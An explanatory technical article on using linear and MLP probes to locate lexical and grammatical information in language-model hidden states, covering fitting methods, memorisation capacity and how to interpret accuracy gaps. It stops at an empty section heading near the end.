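# Linear and nonlinear probes as evidence of where language models hold lexical and grammatical information

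## What does comparing a linear with a nonlinear probe set out to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as the tense of a verb, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts well on text outside its training data, those numbers must contain some information about the property. Researchers have probed neural networks for language in this way since about 2015. Some of them compare a linear probe, which can only add up the numbers with fixed weights, to a nonlinear probe, which can combine them in more complicated ways. They take the difference between the two scores as a sign of the form in which the model holds the property. This inference is intuitive, but it can fail for several reasons.

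### Hidden states, lexemes and inflections

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. BERT Base, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32. In a transformer, the design behind both, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

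h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's hidden state, meaning its vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which is two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the hidden state after layer 30 is the token's starting vector plus everything the thirty layers have added. The starting vector, which depends on the token and not on the sentence around it, is therefore still a term in the sum, along with a growing number of others.

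A word's lexeme (the word underlying its various forms) and its inflection (its grammatical form) have drawn particular attention. *Walk* and *walked* share a lexeme, as do *jump* and *jumped*, while *walked* and *jumped* share an inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use these four words to ask whether language models group words by shared meaning or by shared grammar. A model can do both, since a vector with a thousand coordinates has room for both groupings. The two properties make very different tasks for a probe, because English has a handful of inflectional categories and many thousands of lexemes. A lexeme probe therefore has far more classes to tell apart and far fewer examples of each.

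### A probing experiment, step by step

Li and Subramani's procedure is typical. They start from treebanks, collections of sentences in which every word is labelled with its base form and grammatical features. They feed each full sentence to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the target word's hidden state after every layer. If the model splits the word into several tokens, they use the last one, because earlier research found word-level meaning there. For each layer, they train one probe to predict the lexeme from the hidden state and another to predict the inflection, then score both on examples not used in training. They plot these accuracies against layer number for each of 25 models.

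A linear probe computes one score per class. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, usually plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins. Geometrically, the boundary between any two classes is flat. An MLP probe puts a hidden layer in between: it computes a number of weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function, and only then adds up the results into class scores. The usual function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Li and Subramani's MLP probe has 64 of these intermediate units; others have used a thousand. (The model contains MLPs too, as part of every layer. The MLP probe is a separate classifier of the same general type, and the model never sees its output.)

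In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) defines probing performance as a function of the probe, the probing data, the model and the model's training data. The probing data alone can make a large difference. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a task in which a classifier must name the tense of a sentence's main verb. They kept every target verb form out of either the training or the test sentences, so that a probe could not simply memorize that *walked* is past tense. But verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, and a classifier that looked only at which words the sentence contained, with no neural network, got 77.7 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe with 78 percent accuracy on that task would therefore have shown very little about any model.

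### Four points that no straight line can separate

The case for using a nonlinear probe rests on the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x1 and x2, each either 1 or −1, which gives four possible points. Suppose also that the model marks past tense by giving the coordinates the same sign, and present tense by giving them opposite signs.

A linear probe computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and predicts "past" when the result is positive. Its scores for the two past-tense points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b because the weights cancel. Its scores for the two present-tense points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2b. For the probe to classify all four points correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four points correctly.

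A probe needs only two ReLU units to do better than a linear one. One unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and the other computes ReLU(−x1 − x2). Their sum is the absolute value |x1 + x2|, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 from this sum puts every point on the correct side of zero.

| Point (x1, x2) | Tense | Linear score: x1 + x2 − 1 | MLP score: ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1 |
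|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | past | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| (−1, −1) | past | −3, wrong | 1, correct |
| (1, −1) | present | −1, correct | −1, correct |
| (−1, 1) | present | −1, correct | −1, correct |

An ordinary training run would produce a linear probe that does worse than the table suggests. When the four points are equally common, neither coordinate correlates with tense, so least-squares fitting sets both weights to zero and the probe can only guess. The two coordinates together still determine the tense, so the linear probe fails only because of how the points are arranged. If the next layer computed the product x1·x2 and wrote it to a third coordinate, the linear probe would succeed, even though the hidden state would contain no more information about tense than before.

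### Why some researchers chose linear probes and others MLPs

Early probing was mostly linear. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) recounts that in 2015 Köhn and Gupta's group trained linear classifiers on static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. A year later, several groups independently began probing the inner layers of deep networks.

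*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studies image networks and gives two reasons for using linear probes. First, the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to arrange the data in a way that a linear classifier can use. Linear probes at different layers measure how far this has progressed. Second, training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimisation can't get stuck in a false minimum, and a bad score isn't due to an unlucky run. On ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block measured.

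That result seems odd at first, because a network that processes an image can keep or lose information about it but never add any. Alain and Bengio explain it by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the same picture, the raw file printed as rows of digits. The dump contains more information, but only the picture helps a person who needs to notice the lion in time. On this view, a probe should measure how easy information is to use, and a probe powerful enough to decode the hex dump would not measure that. For the same reason, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used only linear probes in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, to find which linguistic information is easily extracted.

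Others wanted to know whether the information was there at all. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) gave their probe one hidden layer of ReLU units, arguing that a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract something useful from a good representation. Conneau and colleagues gave each of their tasks 100,000 training sentences so that they could train classifiers with many parameters, in case a model encoded a property nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang judged that by 2019 MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones.

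The disagreement stayed mild because it seemed to make little practical difference. Belinkov and colleagues mention in a footnote that a linear classifier gave them lower scores but similar trends, and Belinkov later found a few other studies with the same pattern. These studies were mostly meant to rank layers or models, and if both probes give the same ranking, the choice between them hardly matters. The choice does matter when the result is the difference between the two scores, as in the work of Li and Subramani, who compare the probes to infer whether a model encodes a property linearly or nonlinearly.

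### What each outcome is supposed to mean

Write "accuracy gap" for the MLP probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's accuracy at the same layer. There are four outcomes to interpret.

When both probes are accurate, the standard conclusion is that the layer holds the property in a form that can be recovered with weighted sums, so the MLP's extra power doesn't help. For example, Hewitt and Liang probed for part of speech in the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent rather than transformer layers. The linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate, and an MLP with one hidden layer was 97.3 percent accurate.

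**If only the MLP probe is accurate**, researchers conclude that the information is present but arranged nonlinearly, as in the XOR example. In practice, the difference in accuracy is a matter of degree. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on in the sentence's grammatical structure. The equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of vectors reached 89.0 percent accuracy, an MLP with one hidden layer 92.3, and one with two hidden layers 93.9. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo holds some information about syntax that the simpler function cannot extract. But the larger probes may instead have learned more of the task themselves. To measure how much a probe can learn that way, the same paper introduced control tasks, in which each word form gets a random but fixed label.

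**Both probes are inaccurate.** Early papers tended to conclude that the property was missing, although some added that it might be present in a form of no use to the model. This is the weakest of the four inferences. Conneau and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce the sentence from it. Its vectors ought to contain the words, since the network has to reproduce them. But an MLP probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right only 23.3 percent of the time on these vectors, compared with 91.6 percent on a plain average of word vectors. They guess that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex way that their MLP could not easily read.

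When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing from the vector, or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by experiment. On tasks where a linear probe on ELMo did badly, they also tried an MLP and a small recurrent network with nearly the same number of parameters. The MLP used only the word's own vector, while the recurrent network could also use the vectors of earlier words. In detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the MLP 47.5 and the recurrent probe 48.9. Since access to earlier words added only 1.4 points, they concluded that the information was in the word's own vector and the linear probe had been too weak. On the other task, naming the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's parse tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. They took the recurrent probe's clear lead as a sign that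 the word's vector lacked some of the information the task needs. That is reasonable, though a bigger MLP might have narrowed the gap.

**If the linear probe is more accurate,** the cause is the MLP probe rather than the information in the layer, because a sufficiently wide MLP can compute anything a linear probe can. For any number s, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s, so two ReLU units can pass a weighted sum through unchanged. An MLP that does worse had too few hidden units or too little data, or it learned patterns that did not hold in the test examples. Hewitt and Liang found a small example in their part-of-speech results. Their MLP was slightly better on many categories, but it often labelled singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in a company name, as plural. They suspect that it combined a cue for plurality with a cue for names, which the linear probe was less able to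 do.

Li and Subramani similarly interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's additional capacity picks up spurious correlations. But their gap is a difference in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. An MLP can have higher accuracy but lower selectivity than a linear probe at the same layer, so a negative gap in their sense does not mean that the linear probe made fewer mistakes.

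### Three meanings of "where"

Researchers who ask where a model holds a property may be asking about its depth (the layers at which a probe can read it), its form (linear or otherwise), or the number of hidden-state coordinates that carry it. These questions are easy to confuse, and a pair of probe curves provides much better evidence about some than others.

The two curves give evidence about both the depth at which a property is held and its form. If the linear curve rises between layers 5 and 6 while the MLP curve stays level, layer 6 probably rearranged information that was already there, like the product x1·x2 above. If both curves rise, the property may have reached this token from elsewhere in the sentence. This is consistent with Alain and Bengio's rule that layers never add information, because the rule applies to a network's representation of the whole input, and attention can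 move information from one token's hidden state to another's.

The curves don't show how many coordinates a property occupies, since both probes receive the entire vector. Accuracy could be the same whether the property sits in a single coordinate or is spread over all of them. If one applied the same rotation to every hidden state, a linear probe could rotate its weights to match and lose no accuracy, but a property that had occupied one coordinate would now be spread across many. There is also no particular reason to expect a property to occupy a single coordinate in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles out individual axes, unlike inside the model's MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Finding out how many coordinates a property occupies requires examining the probe itself as well as its score. In 2019,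 Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of trained probes to pick out individual neurons.

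## What does a linear probe assume, and when does it mislead?

The definition of a linear probe doesn't specify how to find its weights. Researchers mostly use logistic regression or ridge regression, which can give very different accuracies on the same hidden states. A low score may therefore be due to the fitting method, even when flat boundaries would separate the classes well. A high score can also mislead, because a linear probe with thousands of inputs can memorise a lot.

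### Two ways to find the weights

Hewitt and Liang used multinomial logistic regression, which turns the class scores into probabilities:

P(c | h) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where s(c) = a(c)·h + b(c)

Here h is the hidden state, a(c) is the list of weights for class c, b(c) is a constant, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes j. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(correct class | h) over the training examples. No formula gives the best weights directly, so an optimiser improves them step by step.

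Li and Subramani used ridge regression. They put the hidden states of the training words into a matrix X, with one row per word, and the labels into a matrix Y, with one column per class. Each row of Y is one-hot, meaning that it has a 1 in the correct class's column and 0 everywhere else. The weights are then

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, 0.01 in their experiments. This W minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which is the total squared difference between the scores and the ones and zeros in Y, plus a penalty on large weights. A single calculation gives the answer, which is convenient for anyone fitting probes to every layer of 25 models.

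The two methods penalise different mistakes. Squared error is lowest when the correct class scores exactly 1, so it penalises a score of 3 as much as a score of −1, although 3 would be a confident and correct answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others.

The effect of the ridge penalty also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If every coordinate were ten times larger, weights a tenth of the size would produce the same scores, and the penalty would fall to a hundredth. Along each principal direction of X, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared values of the training hidden states in that direction. With λ = 0.01, it keeps 99 percent of the weight when s² is 1 but only half when s² is 0.01. Scales vary a lot between models, so the same λ can regularise their probes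 by different amounts. Li and Subramani found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30 to 40, in its final layers.

### A class that never wins

A small example shows how much the fitting method can matter. Suppose the hidden state has a single coordinate x, and three equally common classes sit at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. Fit a least-squares probe with a constant term and no penalty. (Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to the hidden state supplies the constant.)

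For the left class, the target values at the three points are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1/3 and the best slope is −1/2, so the fitted score is 1/3 − x/2. The right class's score is the mirror image, 1/3 + x/2. The middle class has targets 0, 1 and 0, which are symmetric around zero, so its best slope is zero and its score is 1/3 everywhere.

The middle class therefore never has the highest score on its own. The left class scores higher for every negative x, the right class scores higher for every positive x, and all three tie at x = 0. Statisticians call this masking. A ridge penalty doesn't help, since it flattens the two sloping lines but leaves all three crossing at the same point.

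A softmax probe has no trouble with the same data. The scores −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1 are also linear in x, and they put every point in the right class:

| x | Correct class | Least-squares scores (left, middle, right) | Softmax probe's scores (left, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | left | 0.83, 0.33, −0.17 | 1, 0, −3 |
| 0 | middle | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (tie) | −1, 0, −1 |
| 1 | right | −0.17, 0.33, 0.83 | −3, 0, 1 |

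An MLP probe trained with cross-entropy could also classify all three points correctly. A researcher who compared it with the least-squares probe would find an accuracy gap of about 33 percentage points and, following the standard interpretation, conclude that the layer holds the property nonlinearly. That conclusion would be wrong, because flat boundaries at x = −1/2 and x = 1/2 separate the classes.

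Li and Subramani fitted their linear probes by ridge regression but trained their MLP probes with cross-entropy, so the two differ in their loss function as well as in the hidden layer. It's hard to say how much this affected their results. Masking of the kind in the table is unlikely for inflection. Their English data has eight inflectional categories, and every hidden state has at least 768 coordinates, which is enough room for a linear map that sends each category's average hidden state to its own one-hot vector. Masking can't be ruled out in the same way for lexemes, because the same data contains 7,848 of them and the widest hidden states have only 4,096 coordinates.

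Rare categories could be a problem even for inflection. Averaged over the layers of BERT Base, the MLP probe was 0.3 points more accurate than the ridge probe on singular nouns but 18 points more accurate on superlatives, which make up 283 of the 54,816 words. Least squares tends to give rare classes low scores because almost all of their targets are zero, so the loss function may explain part of that difference. But a nonlinear encoding of superlatives would produce the same pattern. Fitting a softmax linear probe to the same hidden states would take little compute and would help distinguish these explanations.

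### How many random labels can a flat boundary fit?

A linear probe's power to learn a task by itself grows with the number of coordinates, and a result Thomas Cover proved in 1965 shows by how much. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they seem too simple to do this.

Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. Cover counted how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate, assuming that the points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count is the same wherever the points lie:

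C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retells the proof, which adds one point at a time. Suppose a boundary produces some labelling of the first N points. If a boundary that produces the same labelling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly in either direction gives the new point either label. Otherwise, only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings let the new point take either label, and each of these produces one extra labelling. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

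We can check the formula on the XOR problem, which has four points with two coordinates each. A constant term adds a third coordinate, so d = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The other two are XOR itself and XOR with the labels swapped.

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable. This equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is no larger than d, the chance is 1, so a linear probe can fit any labels. When N is 2d, the chance is one half.

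In high dimensions, the chance that a random labelling is linearly separable falls sharply as the number of points passes 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. BERT Base's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so 2d is 1,536. A normal approximation in an explanatory note, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, implies that a random labelling is separable with a probability of about 99.99 percent for 1,400 points, but below 1 in 20,000 for 1,700. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) shows more generally that when the number of points is below 2d by any fixed margin, the chance that a random labelling can't be separated shrinks exponentially as d grows.

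With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can probably fit random two-way labels on about 8,000 points. That isn't a weak classifier.

### Do wider models make linear probes better memorisers?

Li and Subramani's results provide some evidence on this question. Their tables list accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control-task accuracy, where the labels are random. The following figures are for linear probes on the inflection task at depth 0, the start of the network. Width is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and split words are words the model's tokenizer breaks into several tokens.

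| Model | Width d | 2d | Split words | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 1,536 | 7% | 0.586 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1,536 | 42% | 0.592 |
| BERT Large | 1,024 | 2,048 | 7% | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2% | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 3,072 | 36% | 0.714 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 3,200 | 42% | 0.640 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 4,608 | 17% | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 2,304 | 4,608 | 17% | 0.707 |
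| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 8,192 | 36% | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 8,192 | 36% | 0.871 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 8,192 | 39% | 0.925 |

Control accuracy mostly rises with width, from 0.586 in BERT Base to 0.925 in Pythia. A possible reason, based on Cover's theorem, is that a linear probe can fit more arbitrary labels when the hidden state is wider. But the models also differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of width.

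The theorem also doesn't apply exactly, because it concerns two labels and the inflection task has eight. The English data contains 11,720 word forms, more than 2d for any model in the table, so one wouldn't expect a perfect fit even for Pythia. A probe can still score well, because common words appear many times and memorising their labels is enough to get most of the test examples right.

Tokenisation can't explain why BERT Base has lower control accuracy than Pythia. Li and Subramani represent a split word by its last token, so two words that end in the same token can start with identical vectors, and no probe can then give them different labels. This should lower control accuracy in models that split many words, but BERT splits far fewer words than Pythia and still scores lower. If anything, tokenisation makes the effect of width look smaller than it is.

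Other differences do favour the wider models. The two BERT models in the study convert all text to lower case, so *March* and *march* begin with the same vector. This probably matters little, since DeBERTa has the same width as BERT Large and scores only slightly higher. BERT and GPT-2 also add a position vector to each token's starting vector, so the same word has a different vector at each place in the sentence. Llama, Pythia and Qwen don't do this. GPT-2 XL is slightly wider than Qwen2.5-1.5B but scores 7 points lower, so the position vectors may well affect the score.

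Width doesn't explain some of the differences in score. OLMo and Llama have equally wide hidden states and split nearly the same share of words, but their scores are about 10 points apart. The two versions of Gemma are also about 10 points apart, though they have the same width and tokenizer. The scale of the starting vectors could be responsible, because ridge regression is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, but these results aren't enough to confirm that.

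The strongest evidence against a simple width effect is that, a quarter of the way through the networks, control accuracy is 0.485 for BERT Base and 0.455 for Llama, even though Llama is more than five times as wide. Cover's theorem counts labellings of isolated points, a restriction that *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) makes explicit. Once attention has mixed in the context, each word form corresponds to a cloud of points, one for each sentence it appears in, and the probe must give the entire cloud the same label. The spread of these clouds could easily matter more than the network's width.

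Real hidden states also aren't in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when this condition fails. But *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes Elizabeth Gardner's result that capacity is higher for correlated inputs than for random ones, though it still grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. So 2d is a rough guide to how much a linear probe can memorise, and it is better to measure the capacity for the particular model being probed. Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo. Their linear probe got 71.2 percent of random part-of-speech labels right, and they concluded that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorisation.

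### Why linear readability could matter to the model

A better argument for linear probes than their supposed weakness is that any property they can read is one that the next step of the model could also read with a weighted sum. Both parts of a transformer layer, attention and the MLP, begin by multiplying the (rescaled) hidden state by matrices. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. This argument extends Alain and Bengio's reasoning about the last layer of an image classifier to every layer of a transformer. Elhage and colleagues made it in 2022, reasoning that a neuron in the next layer can select a linear feature directly, whereas a nonlinear feature would take more than one step.

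This argument only concerns what the model could do in a single step. The next layer's MLP can turn a property in XOR form into a linear one, which later layers can use. The output matrix doesn't require every property to be linear by the final layer either. A model like Llama uses it to predict the next token, and that doesn't require the current word's lexeme to stay linearly readable.

Many researchers go further and assume that models store features linearly in general. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out that it combines two claims, which people often treat as equivalent:

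- **Linear representation:** the hidden state is a sum, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that feature.
- **Linear accessibility:** each feature has a probe vector pᵢ for which pᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

Substituting the sum into the probe shows how the first can hold without the second. The result is zᵢ(pᵢ·aᵢ) plus an interference term zⱼ(pᵢ·aⱼ) for every other feature j. If there are more features than coordinates, the model can't eliminate all the interference, but the errors can stay small as long as only a few features are active at once.

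Garg and colleagues worked out how many coordinates a representation needs for its features to be read out linearly. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. About k² log m coordinates are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing show that about k log(m/k) coordinates are enough.

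Using random unit vectors as both the feature vectors and their probes gives a sufficient width for linear readout. If every pair of vectors has an inner product below ε/k in absolute value, then k active features cause a total interference of less than ε. Random vectors achieve inner products below μ once the width is about (log m)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives a width of about (k² log m)/ε². A nonlinear decoder needs less width because it can solve for all the features together. Among the sets of feature strengths that would produce exactly this hidden state, it finds the one with the smallest total size.

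The explicit formula in their proof implies that, for 10,000 features with five active, about 3,800 coordinates are enough to keep the error within 1/2. That tolerance is enough to tell a feature that is present from one that is absent. With ten active features, about 15,300 coordinates suffice. A trained model might arrange its vectors more efficiently than a random construction does, but the lower bound shows that the number of coordinates needed still grows almost as fast as the square of k, the number of active features.

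These results partly support linear probes. For a fixed k, the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the width, so linear readout isn't a severe restriction when few features are active. But the results also show that a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a property is stored nonlinearly. The model may have stored it as one term in a plain sum, with too many other active terms for a weighted sum to isolate it.

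It's less clear what the capacity result implies about the accuracy gap. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a monotonic activation function (one that never reverses the order of its inputs, such as ReLU) to a linear probe doesn't substantially reduce the required width. They leave open the case of decoders with two layers of weights, such as an ordinary MLP probe. Their definition of linear readout is also slightly stricter than what a softmax probe needs, because each feature must pass its own threshold. In the three-class example above, the middle class fails this test because no threshold on a weighted sum picks out x = 0 alone, but the softmax probe still finds it by comparing scores.

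A linear probe's success also doesn't show how the model structures the information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a sum with one vector per number can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that models instead store a sum of products, each combining a filler, such as the number 7, with a role, such as third position. Multiplying this sum by a suitable vector recovers the filler in one role and cancels the others. A linear probe can do this because the operation is linear.

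They tested the idea on sentences of the form "the ⟨subject⟩ will ⟨verb⟩ the ⟨object⟩", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. In three large language models, including Qwen3-8B, a fitted filler-role structure explained over 60 percent of the variance in the hidden state at the final full stop. Linear probes built from this structure, without classifier training, performed about as well as trained probes. The sentences are very uniform, so the result may not carry over to normal text. Still, a linear probe for the subject of a sentence would succeed whether the model gives each subject its own independent direction or builds those directions from reusable vectors for words and roles.

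## What does a nonlinear probe assume, and when does it mislead?

Training an MLP probe involves more choices than fitting a linear one, including the number of layers and hidden units and when to stop training. Any of these can change the accuracy gap between the two probes even though the language model stays the same. In the worst case in Li and Subramani's tables, an MLP probe predicts 7.5 percent of lexemes correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states predicts 53.0 percent.

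### From hidden state to class scores

The MLP probe that Li and Subramani trained has the form

P(c | h) = softmax(ReLU(hW₁)W₂)

where h is a hidden state with d coordinates, written as a row. The matrix W₁ has d rows and 64 columns, and W₂ has 64 rows and one column per class. W₁ produces the 64 weighted sums, and W₂ combines them into class scores after the ReLU.

A probe's width is its number of intermediate units. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises steadily on the other, so extra units let the class boundaries bend in more places. Depth is the number of hidden layers. A second hidden layer bends the first layer's output again, so the same number of units can produce much more complicated boundaries. The extra layer also makes the probe better at learning the task by itself.

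No formula gives the best weights, so an optimiser starts from random ones and improves them in small steps. Because the problem isn't convex, two runs can end with different probes. Researchers usually restrain the training. With early stopping, they check the probe on validation examples, which play no part in setting the weights, and stop once its accuracy on them no longer improves. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, much like the ridge penalty on a linear probe. Both make it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples, but too much of either prevents it from learning the real task. Li and Subramani used weight decay and set aside 10 percent of their data to choose such settings.

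### Universal approximation needs width and data

Li and Subramani justify the MLP probe with the universal approximation theorem, which Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. It guarantees that an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough hidden units.

A probe with 64 ReLU units may be too small to classify every point correctly. If the hidden state has a single coordinate, each unit adds at most one bend to the probe's score, so the score has at most 65 straight pieces, and each piece can cross zero at most once. If 100 points along the line alternate between past and present tense, a correct probe needs 99 crossings. No choice of weights would let the 64-unit probe classify all the points, although a probe with 100 units could do it.

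The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them from limited examples. The English training set contains about 38,000 words for 7,848 lexemes, an average of about five per lexeme, and many lexemes must have fewer.

Results in other languages suggest that the amount of data matters a lot. The figures below are lexeme accuracies halfway through the Goldfish language models, each of which covers one language.

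| Language | Words in dataset | Lexemes | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 20,881 | 3,776 | 0.968 | 0.459 |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 0.714 | 0.916 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 20,943 | 0.758 | 0.814 |

The MLP probe does worse than the linear one on the two smallest datasets and better on the three largest. The number of lexemes can't explain this, since Turkish has the fewest. The languages also differ in other ways, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Halfway through mT5-Base, a multilingual model, the MLP probe does worse in all of these languages except French. Still, the MLP probe probably did worse on Turkish because it didn't learn the task, so the Turkish row isn't evidence that the model stores Turkish lexemes in an especially linear way.

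### When does a gap indicate nonlinearity?

Interpretability courses teach the standard inference as a rule of thumb. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, for example, advises students to compare linear and MLP probes because the gap between them "reveals nonlinearity". This inference holds only if the nonlinear family contains the linear one, so that every linear probe is also a possible MLP probe, and both probes come close to the best their families can do. If the first condition fails, a zero or negative gap may only mean that the MLP was too small to match the linear probe.

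Whether the families are nested depends on the number of classes. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the weight counts are:

| Task | Classes | Weights in linear probe | Weights in MLP probe | Nested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 8 | 32,768 | 262,656 | yes |
| Lexeme | 7,848 | 32,145,408 | 764,416 | no |

For inflection, the linear probe computes eight weighted sums. Two ReLU units can pass one sum through unchanged, so the nonlinear probe can copy the linear probe with 16 of its 64 hidden units and use the other 48 for nonlinear computation.

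For lexemes, the linear probe has 42 times as many weights as the MLP. It can compute up to 4,096 independent weighted sums, while the MLP's 64 ReLU units can pass on only 32, or 64 if each unit has a constant large enough to keep it positive. All 7,848 of the MLP's class scores are mixtures of the same 64 numbers, so its table of scores for all words and classes has a rank of at most 64, compared with up to 4,096 for the linear probe.

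The rank limit set by the narrow layer makes the task harder but not impossible, and the number of weights doesn't show how much harder. Even two hidden units could in principle distinguish 7,848 lexemes. Suppose each lexeme has a weight vector of length 1, and these vectors are spaced evenly along a quarter circle. If the two units output a lexeme's own vector, that lexeme gets the highest score, 1, but its nearest neighbours score only about 0.00000002 less, so a tiny error would change the answer. Sixty-four units allow much larger gaps between scores. One of Li and Subramani's MLP probes was 97.6 percent accurate on lexemes at the start of Pythia 6.9B.

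Differences in probe size can distort comparisons between models. Averaged over layers, the MLP probe identified the lexeme of 77.5 percent of nouns in BERT Base and 77.4 percent in Pythia, while the linear probe identified 63.6 percent in BERT and 85.6 percent in Pythia. The linear probe's higher accuracy in Pythia could come largely from its size, since it has about 32 million weights there and 6 million in BERT, while the MLP has 64 hidden units in both. The results therefore don't establish that BERT stores lexemes nonlinearly and Pythia doesn't.

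The lack of nesting can only hurt the MLP's performance, so it can't explain a positive gap. A positive gap on lexemes is therefore better evidence than a negative one, although the difference in loss functions could still cause it.

Researchers could make the MLP probe include every linear probe as a special case by adding a direct linear path, so that the scores are hA + ReLU(hW₁)W₂. Setting W₂ to zero leaves an ordinary linear probe. To predict lexemes from 4,096 coordinates, this probe would need 32.9 million weights, only slightly more than the linear probe alone.

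Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, used a related design for a different purpose. They placed an MLP between a frozen language model and a probing classifier, with each MLP layer adding its output to its input. If the MLP's weights are zero, the classifier receives the original hidden state, so the MLP and classifier together can compute anything the classifier can compute alone. Adding the MLP consistently improved scores across eight grammatical and semantic tasks. Zhou and colleagues say this improves the language model's representations. One could equally describe the MLP and classifier together as a stronger probe, since the language model didn't change.

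### MLP probes that failed to train

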